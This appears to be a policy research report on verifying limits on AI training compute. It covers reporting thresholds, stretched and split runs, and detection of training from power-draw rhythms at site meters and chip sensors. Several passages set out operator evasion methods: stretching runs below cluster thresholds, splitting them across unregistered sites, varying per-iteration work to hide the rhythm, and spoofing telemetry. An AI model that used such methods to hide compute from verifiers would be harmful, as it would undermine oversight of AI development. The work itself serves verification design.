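The United States briefly had a reporting rule with one threshold for total computation and another for speed. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.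 Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set others.

At 40% utilisation, a site exactly at the cluster threshold performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so it could reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A site with half the capacity would need 58 days, and one with a quarter would need 116, about the length of an ordinary frontier run. Neither of these smaller sites had to report as a cluster. Meta's 16,384 H100s had about a sixth of the threshold capacity and, in the H100 example, would take 177 days.

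A developer that trained a model at a smaller site was still legally required to report it. A list of clusters would have helped the government check whether developers were reporting all their runs, but many sites that could do a long, low-power run would not have been on it.

Another part of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, a model met that description if it both required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who rented half that capacity for two months could have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations without meeting the definition, so the cloud company would have had no duty to report the customer.

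The order also left unclear how large a site had to be to meet the cluster threshold because, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, it did not specify the precision of the operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10^20 operations per second is roughly the peak of 100,000 H100s, which draw 140 MW in the worked example. H100s are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 chips drawing 70 MW would meet the threshold. Under either interpretation, some sites that could finish the run within four months fall below the threshold.

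To cover every site that could perform 10^26 operations in a year by itself, a cluster threshold would have to be about 8 × 10^18 operations per second, assuming 40% utilisation. For two years it would be 4 × 10^18, a twenty-fifth of the figure in Executive Order 14110. The thresholds in the international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues match much more closely. As Rahman describes it, the agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or two and a half in 8-bit with the full theoretical gain, so an operator with one unregistered cluster could not finish within the two-year limit. A threshold this low avoids a mismatch like the one in the executive order, but it requires the verifier to keep track of very small clusters.

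The order's partial successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, has neither threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new order asks developers to join a voluntary review and selects models by their cyber capabilities.

### Stretching over time and splitting over places

Splitting a run across several sites also lowers the power at each one, but unlike stretching, it doesn't lower the combined power. If an operator divides a 45 MW run among ten sites, each draws 4.5 MW and the run still takes 90 days. The combined power usually rises because communication between the sites makes the run less efficient. If the operator instead stretches the run to two years at a single site, the power falls to 5.5 MW. A verifier who could add up the power of every site involved would still see 45 MW in the split run, but this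 would not help detect the stretched one.

An operator can both lengthen a run and split it between sites. In Rahman's cheapest configuration for passing 10^24 FLOP under the proposed agreement, two sites with 16 H100s each train in 8-bit arithmetic within the 740-day limit. The 32 chips would draw about 45 kW in the worked example, as much as 40 American homes. Most of the reduction in power comes from the length of the run, since doing the same work in 100 days would take about 240 chips. Splitting the 32 chips between two sites doesn't reduce their total power, but it means that neither site has to register.

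### Published analyses of longer runs

No published study appears to have tested whether a verifier using a power threshold can detect a training run that an operator has stretched out. The case here rests on simple arithmetic from chip ratings, typical utilisation and measurements of idle draw. The basic relation, that a longer run draws less power, is not in doubt.

Among studies of power meters, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* comes closest to testing longer runs. It simulates eight ways of disguising a run's power pattern, but none makes the run longer. Its results suggest that a longer run would be more likely to be detected at a site with a suitable meter. Against the most effective disguise, the detector flagged 44% of simulated runs within an hour and 87% within a day. The extra time helps the verifier only if a meter is already in place, and stretching the run may keep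 the site too small to be given one.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) analyzes stretching directly, but for a different kind of check, in which a verifier regularly inspects a random sample of AI chips for traces of a large training run. A longer run needs fewer chips, so each round of inspections is less likely to pick one of them, but the run also lasts through more rounds. If it takes four times as long on a quarter of the chips, the expected number of inspections that reach a chip in the run is the same. The paper finds that stretching raises the chance of evasion by less than 5%.

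The inspections work because they sample chips over time, and the run needs the same number of chip-hours however long it lasts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise measures computing by the number of chips and how long they are used, and proposes that verifiers account for a large share of that chip time. Both methods require the verifier to know where the chips are. A single power reading requires less access, but it provides no further evidence as the run continues.

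Rahman discusses the choice between fast and slow runs but doesn't calculate the effect on power. A slower operation that uses less hardware is cheaper and less visible, but it gives whistleblowers, inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to expose it. Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to accept that risk and train for as long as is practical.

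## What limits the length of a training run

Frontier developers usually train a model for about three months, although a longer run would need fewer chips and less power. Chips and training methods improve every year, but a developer may be unable to switch to new ones during a run, so a model trained over several years could be out of date before it is finished. A long run also ties up the developer's money in one project while competitors win customers with earlier releases. If engineers find an error halfway through a two-year run, they can lose a year of work, compared with six weeks in a three-month run.

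Most of these reasons are commercial, so they may not deter an operator who is hiding a run.

### The best length for a fixed finishing date

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) work out how long an AI developer should train a model. They consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline who must decide when to buy chips and start training. Waiting gives the developer better chips and methods but leaves less time for the run.

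Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, each operation counts as three. Suppose that the effective compute a dollar buys per day of training grows at a rate g, and that a run keeps its original chips and methods throughout. A developer who starts T years before the finishing date has chips and methods that are worse than the latest ones on that date by a factor of e^(−gT), but can use them for T years:

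Result ∝ T × e^(−gT)

The slope of this function is e^(−gT) × (1 − gT). It is positive while T is less than 1/g and negative afterwards, so the best length is T = 1/g.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For threefold yearly progress, g is 1.10 and the best length is 0.91 years, or about 11 months. For sixfold progress, it is about 7 months. With threefold progress, a developer who starts 11 months before the deadline ends up with 1.5 times as much effective compute as one who spends the same money but starts two years before it.

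Effective compute changes slowly around the best run length. A run twice that long still achieves 74% of the best run's effective compute, and one three times as long achieves 41%. Longer runs are therefore possible, but the formula gives the point where extra time stops helping a developer with a deadline.

Sevilla and colleagues first considered only hardware improvements. They estimated that the performance a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years, which makes the best length for a training run 3.6 years. Adding algorithmic progress shortened this to 1.2 years, and adding growth in training budgets shortened it to 6.5 months, because a developer who waits also has more to spend. Their estimate of algorithmic progress, a 44-fold gain over seven years, came from computer vision, and they suspected it was too low for language models.

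Sevilla and colleagues' calculation of the best run length assumes a fixed deadline, which real developers often don't have. They reply that many companies start runs at different times, so the largest model released in any quarter will tend to come from a company whose run was close to the best length. The calculation also assumes that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity has a reason to wait until shortly before the deadline, then train briefly on many chips.

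### Current rates of progress

In a later update, Epoch AI combines yearly gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.35-fold in chip performance per dollar. The best length for a training run is then 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The update leaves out growing budgets, since developers can probably add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

Hardware has improved faster recently. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. But it found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as companies moved their spending to Blackwell chips. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on when the next generation of chips arrives.

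Algorithms matter more to the result, and their rate of progress is much less certain. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one scale of capability and compares the scores with training compute. Its central estimate is sixfold, with a range from no progress to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The highest estimate, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is 16- to 60-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. A developer at the frontier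 may not get the full benefit, because some ways of catching up, such as training a small model on a larger model's output, require a more capable model to exist already.

Some of the measured progress may come from making runs larger rather than from waiting. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of it to a few changes that help more in larger runs. The main one was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer who delays a run without making it larger would miss this part of the gain, so the best length would be longer than the usual estimates imply. Epoch AI calculates that the results correspond to 2.23-fold progress a year at 10^23 FLOP,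 but this extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller.

The table applies the 1/g formula to these estimates.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Best length, algorithms only | Best length with chips improving 1.49-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.23-fold | 15 months | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 11 months | 8 months |
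| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6-fold | 6.7 months | 5.5 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 5.2 months | 4.4 months |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 4.3 months | 3.8 months |

The estimates of yearly progress differ by a factor of seven, but the best run length depends on the logarithm of progress, so it varies less, by a factor of about 3.5 if only algorithms improve and 2.6 if chips improve too. Under any of these estimates, a run of several years is not worthwhile for a developer with a deadline.

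### Observed run lengths

Epoch AI lists training times of 89 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 90 for Grok 3, 95 for GPT-4 and 100 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The language model with the longest listed run is Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained for 180 days. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had the longest run on the list, at 296 days, but used only 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

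Training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to reach the limit of roughly nine months around May 2027 (90% confidence interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Much of the growth seems to have come early. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, but the times for the largest models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and Grok 3 in 2025, and the list contains no frontier model newer than Grok 3. If run lengths stop growing, developers who want more training compute will have to use more or faster chips, which would usually raise their power draw and make their sites easier to find.

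Developers do not appear to choose run lengths by the 1/g formula. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the formula on 95 runs, the longest of which lasted six months. That run exceeded only the shortest of the formula's limits, 5.4 months, but developers also behaved in ways that did not fit the theory. Their chips were on average two and a half years old, which roughly halved their performance per dollar. Longer runs also delivered more computation per dollar, so many developers could have gained by training for longer. In a comment on the study, an Epoch AI staff member says that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the downsides of delaying release, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold while progress stays this fast.

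### How the limit depends on the operator's aim

The limit applies most strongly to a developer competing at the frontier. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold, a two-year run achieves 46% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that costs the same and finishes on the same day. The two-year run would need more than twice the budget to match the shorter one.

An operator who only wants to pass a fixed total, such as 10^26 FLOP, doesn't have to keep up with anyone. Better algorithms don't shorten the run either, because the total counts operations, however much the model learns from each. Only better hardware could make it worth waiting. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* covers this case for scientific computing. If a job would take N years on today's computers, waiting s years means that it finishes after

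s + N × e^(−gs)

years. Waiting brings the finish forward only if N is greater than 1/g. When computers double in speed every 18 months, that is 26 months, the figure given in *Computational Asteroseismology*. At the current 1.49-fold improvement in AI chips, it is 30 months. An operator planning a run of one or two years therefore finishes soonest by starting immediately.

An operator hiding a run may care more about low power than an early finish. The 1/g formula applies here too, with g as the growth rate of useful FLOP per joule. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, as EPRI estimates, the run that needs the least power to reach a fixed total by a fixed date lasts about three years. A two-year run, which would draw 5.5 MW at California's threshold in the H100 example, is well within that limit.

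If the operator wants a particular capability and doesn't care how much total computation it takes, waiting becomes attractive again, because better algorithms may eventually let the operator build the model with less computation than the threshold. There would then be no prohibited run to detect.

The limit also weakens if the operator can change chips or methods during the run. Training software regularly saves the model's state so that a run can resume after a failure, and the operator can load the saved model onto newer chips. Sevilla and colleagues find that the best length returns to 3.6 years, with hardware progress alone, if the developer's budget is growing and it spends new money on better chips as the money arrives. An analysis they added in May 2026 gives a best length of 10.2 months if the training methods stay fixed. Using current rates of progress in the same equation, with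 training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, gives about six months.

Methods are harder to change than chips, because a model trained with one network design often cannot be carried over to another. But a reader commenting on *The longest training run* points out that developers can resume a saved run with an improved learning method. If an operator could adopt every improvement immediately, a longer run would never be worse than a shorter one, but the early years would add little. With threefold yearly progress and a constant number of chips, the final year would contribute at least two-thirds of the effective compute, no matter how long the run had lasted.

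### Slower progress under an agreement

An international agreement that restricts AI research would reduce g and so make longer runs more worthwhile. This is the reasoning behind the two-year limit that Rahman assumes. With current growth in hardware, algorithms and spending, the formula in the paper's Appendix A gives a best length of about 4.5 months. For a world under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in investment:

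1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) = 1 / 0.493 = 2.03 years, or 740 days

The growth rates are based on correspondence with the proposal's authors, who intend to stop progress in algorithms and hardware completely. Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic.

Software accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining growth, so the two-year figure depends mainly on how well an agreement could restrict research on algorithms. If software improved twofold a year, the best length for a run would be 15 months. If it improved 25% a year, the best length would be 3.2 years, and if software progress stopped, it would be more than 11 years. At that point the formula no longer sets a practical limit, and the operator's patience and the risk of exposure matter more.

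The risk of exposure can shorten a run considerably. Suppose that inspectors or whistleblowers have a constant chance per year of exposing the operation, whatever its size, and that exposure before the model is finished ends the run. The expected result of a run of length T is proportional to T × e^(−(g + h)T), where h is the rate of exposure, and the best length is 1/(g + h). With Rahman's growth rates and a 50% chance of exposure each year, the best length falls from two years to about ten months. If the risk instead rises in proportion to the number of chips, running half as many for twice as long leaves the overall risk unchanged, so the operator has no reason to hurry. Rahman thinks that even six months would be enough to exceed the relevant thresholds, but reaching the same total in six months instead of two years requires four times as many chips.

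### How long a run should a verifier plan for?

At current rates of progress, a verifier checking commercial developers should plan for runs of three months to about a year. Fourteen months, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, is a reasonable margin. For an operator secretly trying to exceed a fixed total of computation, two years is a better assumption even without an agreement, and three years is a useful test of whether the checks would still work.

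Under an agreement that slows progress, two years is a central estimate, not a maximum. On Rahman's assumptions, a four-year run would still achieve about three-quarters as much as a two-year run with the same budget and finishing date. The verifier would therefore have to lengthen the planning period if algorithmic progress slowed further. It could shorten the period only with good evidence that inspections would probably expose a long run before it finished.

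## Recognising training by the pattern in its power draw

Changes in a site's power from one second to the next may show whether its chips are training a model or serving users, which its average power does not. Chips that train a model together repeat the same cycle, and a fast meter records this as a regular rise and fall in power. Four studies from 2026 test ways of detecting training from such measurements. Only one concerns a meter for a whole site, and its data are simulated. The other three used real chips, with the sensor in the chip or on its power cable.

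### The iteration rhythm

A training run consists of many iterations. In each one, every chip works out corrections to the model from its own share of the data, then the chips exchange results so that they all begin the next iteration with the same parameters. Chips use much more power doing arithmetic than waiting on the network. Since they all compute and wait at about the same time, the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in an iteration rhythm, often about once a second. Serving users normally has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the system keeps adding new ones to the work in progress.

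The swings can be large. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a run on 50,000 chips that draws 35 MW while it computes and 7 MW while the chips communicate. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training power with a smaller drop, about 30%, and a computing phase that fills 55–80% of each cycle. The size of the drop depends partly on how much communication the developer can schedule during computation. A single chip's power draw barely swings, since the chip has no others to wait for. On one A100 drawing 370 W, the cycle changed the power by only a few watts.

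The rhythm also drifts, because each iteration lasts as long as its slowest chip takes. One overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run, sometimes for seconds or hours. A detector that looks for a fixed frequency can therefore miss a run even when nobody is trying to hide it.

### Finding the rhythm at a site's meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues follow the rhythm as it drifts, with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. Their detector works on five minutes of meter readings at a time:

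1. It cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame it calculates a spectrum, which gives the strength of the variation at each frequency. It uses 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz).
3. It divides the strength at each frequency by the median strength in that frame and takes the natural logarithm. This number, the contrast, is high where one frequency stands out.
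4. It picks one frequency in each frame so that the contrasts add up to as much as possible, but subtracts 1 for every step to a neighbouring frequency from one frame to the next.

Score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of steps) / number of frames

There are 23^36 possible paths, and the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. A real rhythm gives a high score because the path can follow it as it slowly moves. With irregular variation, the path has to jump between unrelated peaks, and the penalties for jumping cancel its gains. The detector flags training when the score exceeds about 0.91, which corresponds to a steady line about 2.5 times as strong as the median. In one example, a site serving users scored 0.73.

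Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated sites. One large training run took up 90% of the modelled computing load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. For comparison, they simulated the same sites with a serving workload in place of the large run. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the comparison sites, the detector found at least 96% of the training runs, and all of them when the drift was moderate. A test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

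The training half of the simulation uses Ko and Zhu's model, which matches the general shape of public power traces. The serving half has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues based it on how serving software schedules its work and had no measured traces to check it against. If real serving is more regular than they assume, the detector will raise more false alarms. The threshold comes from only 200 comparison traces, so the 1% rate corresponds to two traces.

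### Meter requirements

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found only 33% of runs. When the meter read often enough but averaged over a full second, it found 32%, because a one-second average covers a whole cycle of a one-second rhythm, so the highs and lows cancel out.

Two readings a second is a bare minimum. At that rate, a rhythm faster than one cycle per second appears at a false, lower frequency, where the detector finds it. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking each reading would remove these rhythms, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range. A verifier buying meters could avoid the problem by asking for 10 readings a second.

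A billing meter that records average power every 15 minutes cannot reveal a one-second rhythm, because each reading averages over about 900 cycles. Even the 28 MW swing in the example from Jensen and colleagues would change a reading by no more than about 10 kW.

The operator's own monitoring may be too slow as well. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its monitoring system reads the most critical equipment at most once every three seconds. A verifier would probably have to install its own meter, which it should do anyway if it doesn't trust the operator's readings. The meter can clamp around a supply cable without touching the computers.

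### Hiding the rhythm

An operator who knows about the detector can try to disguise the run by changing how it behaves. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight types of disguise, which disturb the timing of the iterations, shift the rhythm to another frequency, change the shape of the rise and fall in power, or mix the run with other work. At 43 of the 46 settings they tried, the detector still flagged at least 95% of five-minute windows.

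Only two types hid much more than that. Adding idle time hid up to 24% of windows, but the run then took 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work in each iteration hid 55% of windows, or 73% in its strongest form, without slowing the chips.

Varying the work makes the model learn less from the same computation. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a small language model with 30 million parameters. To reach the same result as ordinary training, the strongest form needed 93% more compute and the other form 267% more. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the 93% to 81%. Llama 3.1-405B has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the test model, and nobody has published a measurement of the extra compute needed at that scale.

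If the penalty holds for large models, it removes much of the benefit of a stretched run. Matching an ordinary run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly four years of training on the 4,000 H100s in the two-year example. To finish in two years, the operator would need about 7,700 chips and 10.6 MW, which is enough power for satellites to find the site reliably.

A verifier watching a site for months also needs a way to combine the evidence from many windows. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so if each were tested separately at a 1% false-alarm rate, a compliant site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the evidence, which starts at 1. For each window they find p, the share of 5,000 comparison windows that score at least as high, and multiply the total by 1 / (2√p). At a compliant site this factor averages 1,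 so the total does not tend to grow. The verifier raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparisons multiplies the total by 35, so two in a row are enough to take it from 1 to past 1,000.

This rule limits false alarms to 0.1% of compliant sites, however long the verifier watches, provided that their windows are independent of each other. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 compliant sites set off an alarm within a day. The rule caught 87% of runs with the strongest disguise within a day. Waiting longer would hardly help with the remaining 13%, because the total did not grow on average for 25 of the 200 disguised runs, so this test would never flag them. Further gains would have to come from a better detector. For example, adding up the evidence from all possible paths raised detection of the strongest disguise from 28% to 36% of windows.

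### Sensors closer to the chip

A site meter measures the combined power use of thousands of chips and everything else in the building. Sensors on individual chips record much more detail, but the verifier needs closer access and many more sensors.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, taking 10 million readings a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The most recognisable part of training was the update to the model's parameters. This step mostly moves data to and from memory, so the power briefly dips.

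Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each of which slowed training by 28–69%. The classifier caught at least 99% of runs with three of them, even when it had not been trained on examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. The classifier caught 48–88% of these runs, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added a rule that checks for the dip.

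The verifier owns the probe, so it doesn't have to trust the operator's reports. But it needs physical access to the chips and protection against tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would need staff on site continuously. Monitoring the two-year run on 4,000 H100s would take 4,000 probes, unless the verifier checked only a sample of the chips.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that built-in sensors on Nvidia chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. If those errors were spread evenly over a site with 10,000 chips serving users, about 300 chips would be wrongly flagged at any moment.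 The verifier could raise the threshold for flagging, but would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari took turns improving the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training that was spread over several chips. It did worst when the evader had a copy of the previous classifier, detecting 43–87% of training hidden in ways that were new to it. But all these results assume that the measurements are genuine. An operator who controls the software could send false readings, so the method needs chips with protected sensors, signed data and monitoring software that the operator can't replace.

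Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses the same kind of probe as Gargiulo and Kulp but a different method. The verifier records the chip doing its declared work, meaning the computing that the operator has told the verifier about, and then flags anything that doesn't resemble those recordings. The method therefore needs no examples of hidden training. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among inference, typically three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the chip was idle for most of that time and served requests for less than half an hour, too short to show how often a busy site would set off alarms.

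The verifier must be able to trust the recordings, which it makes on the operator's chips. If they leave out some declared work, the detector may raise constant alarms, which reveal the mistake, or it may miss training without any sign of a fault. When Kimpson used idle periods to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the examples of normal work, the detector raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. Training that an operator hides in the recordings can have the same effect. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings, and should occasionally test the detector with training that it runs itself. The recordings also need to cover more than one day, because a detector based on a single day's recordings flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

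| Study | Measurement | Main result | Result in the hardest test | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site meter, simulated | At least 96% of undisguised runs, at 1% false alarms | 87% of runs caught within a day | Its own meter and its picture of normal load at the site |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule | Its own probe |
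| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% | The chip's sensors and software |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200, compared with recordings | All 188 hidden episodes | None of the 188, with mismatched recordings | Its own probe and the recordings of declared work |

### Detecting a stretched run

At a site with a suitable meter, a 90-day run gives the detector about 26,000 five-minute windows, and a two-year run gives it about 210,000. But an undisguised run is usually obvious within minutes, so the extra data helps mainly when the rhythm is weak.

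The rhythm of a stretched run may well be weak, because the run draws less power and can be a small part of a large site's load. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the modelled computing load from 90% to as little as 20%, and the detector still flagged every window, but they did not test smaller shares. The two-year run at California's threshold draws 5.5 MW, less than 4% of the load at a 150 MW site.

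Even the result at 20% is weak evidence that training can be detected at a site that mostly serves users. As the main run shrank in the simulation, other training and fine-tuning jobs took over its share of the load, and their own power patterns may have triggered the detector. The evidence is better for a run that makes up half the load, since in a separate test such a run was always flagged when unrelated work made up the other half.

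The verifier can increase the run's share of the measured load by metering smaller parts of the site. Meta's data centre has 60 main switchboards, each rated at about 3 MW. If the chips in a 5.5 MW run were close together, they would account for most of the load on two or three switchboards. An operator could spread the chips out, but then the verifier would find the same rhythm on many switchboards.

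Stretching a run can also slow its rhythm. From the rule of six operations per parameter and token,

Time per iteration = 6 × parameters × tokens per iteration / (chips × useful FLOP/s per chip)

With fewer chips, each iteration takes longer unless the developer processes fewer tokens in it. If a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B is trained on H100s with 16 million tokens per iteration, an iteration takes 3 seconds on 32,000 chips, as in the 90-day run, and 24 seconds on 4,000 chips, as in the two-year run. A 24-second cycle has a frequency of 0.04 Hz, well below the 0.3 Hz where the detector's search begins. Slow cycles occur in practice. Jensen and colleagues use a published power trace in which the largest dips come about every 22 seconds.

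A verifier looking for stretched runs should therefore search lower frequencies too, which requires longer frames. To cover as many cycles of a 24-second rhythm as the present frames cover of a one-second rhythm, each frame would have to last about six and a half minutes, and the whole test would take two hours instead of five minutes. A two-hour test is practical when the run lasts two years, and a meter could take readings every few seconds. But cooling loads and user demand also vary over tens of seconds, and no published test shows how well the detector would work at these lower frequencies.

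None of this helps at a small site that has no meter.

### Other loads with a regular rhythm

The detector looks for a regular cycle in power draw, but other loads can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a non-AI program with a repeating loop, requests reaching a serving system at regular intervals, and the cycling of a chip's power controller. Three classifiers, each using several features of the power trace, all misclassified each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. A faster or more precise meter would not solve this, because different computations can produce the same power pattern.

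The power controller is the least worrying of these at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues found its cycle on a real A100, but the controllers on different chips should not be synchronised, so their combined swing would grow only with the square root of the number of chips. The swing from training grows in proportion to the number of chips. Going from one chip to 10,000 would make the controllers' swing 100 times larger and the training swing 10,000 times larger.

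Inference with a regular rhythm is a more serious problem, because compliant companies do a lot of it. When a company runs a large batch of test questions through a model, or keeps a group of servers only for reading users' prompts, the chips may compute and communicate in step much as they do in training. The verifier could list each site's known rhythms and ignore them, but an operator who knew the list could try to disguise a training run as one of them.

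An alarm is therefore a reason to ask questions and inspect the site, not proof of a violation. The number of inspections could be manageable. If a verifier metered 500 sites, random variation would be expected to cause less than one false alarm in total at the 0.1% rate. Regular loads would probably cause far more false alarms, at the same sites every time. Some sites may also be allowed to fine-tune models or do small training runs, and their power draw would show real iteration rhythms. To tell whether such a run is too large, the verifier also has to estimate its computation.

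### Batteries and power smoothing

Even operators with nothing to hide have a strong reason to flatten the iteration rhythm, because large, regular power swings are bad for the grid. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), these swings stress transformers and other equipment, and utilities have begun to flag them as a reliability concern. Jensen and colleagues report that some new data centres have been refused because of the instability that training can cause. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes recommended conditions for connecting a site to the grid, including limits on how much its power may oscillate. If such limits become common, many honest operators will remove the signal used to detect training at the site meter.

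Batteries or other storage can do this by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they compute. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype for a single rack. When the rack's power suddenly fell by 80%, the power taken from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds, so a meter outside would record almost nothing of swings that repeat every second. Storage costs money and wears out with repeated charging, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) points out, and sites also need their batteries for backup power. For sites with several training jobs, that paper proposes the cheaper method of delaying some jobs by a few seconds so that their power swings partly cancel.

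Even with storage, the rhythm is still present between the battery and the chips, and in the battery's own charging and discharging, so the verifier can put a meter at either point. This is fairly easy if the storage is in a separate building or serves a row of racks. With batteries inside the racks, as in the prototype, the verifier would need a meter in every rack.

Smoothing can also happen in the chips themselves, in which case moving the meter does not help. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have settings that limit how fast their power changes and keep it above a minimum. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025), a joint paper from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes tests of smoothing methods on real hardware and in a simulator. Meta uses software that fills the pauses with meaningless calculations. Ardestani and colleagues report that the training pulses of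 a large cluster were "completely mitigated", with a performance loss of less than 3%.

This seems to conflict with the simulations, in which raising the power during the pauses was one of the eight disguises and hid no windows. The difference may arise because the other jobs at the simulated sites kept their own rhythms. It is also possible that Meta's smoothed power still contains a rhythm too faint to see on a graph but strong enough for the detector. Running the detector on readings from a smoothed site would settle the question, but no such test appears to have been published.

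Filling the pauses uses extra energy, which is a disadvantage for an operator who wants to keep power low. It would raise average power by about a tenth if power drops by 30% during the pauses, as in Ko and Zhu's model, and by about a third if it drops by 80%, as Jensen and colleagues describe.

Operators have a legitimate reason to smooth their power draw, so finding smoothing at a site is not evidence of hidden training. A verifier also can't treat a flat power trace as evidence of compliance unless it knows what equipment and software are behind the meter.

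### Training without a clear rhythm

In asynchronous training, groups of chips work at their own pace and exchange results without waiting for the others, so the chips have no shared rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for synchronous training only, but they also simulated one run with a strongly irregular rhythm to represent asynchronous training. Their three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of its windows. A run divided among several sites is less of a problem if the chips at each site still work in step, because each site then has a rhythm that a local meter can detect.

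Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise from its power draw, and it counts towards California's threshold. In this kind of training, the model produces answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, the same kind of computing as serving users, so only the adjustment looks like ordinary training.

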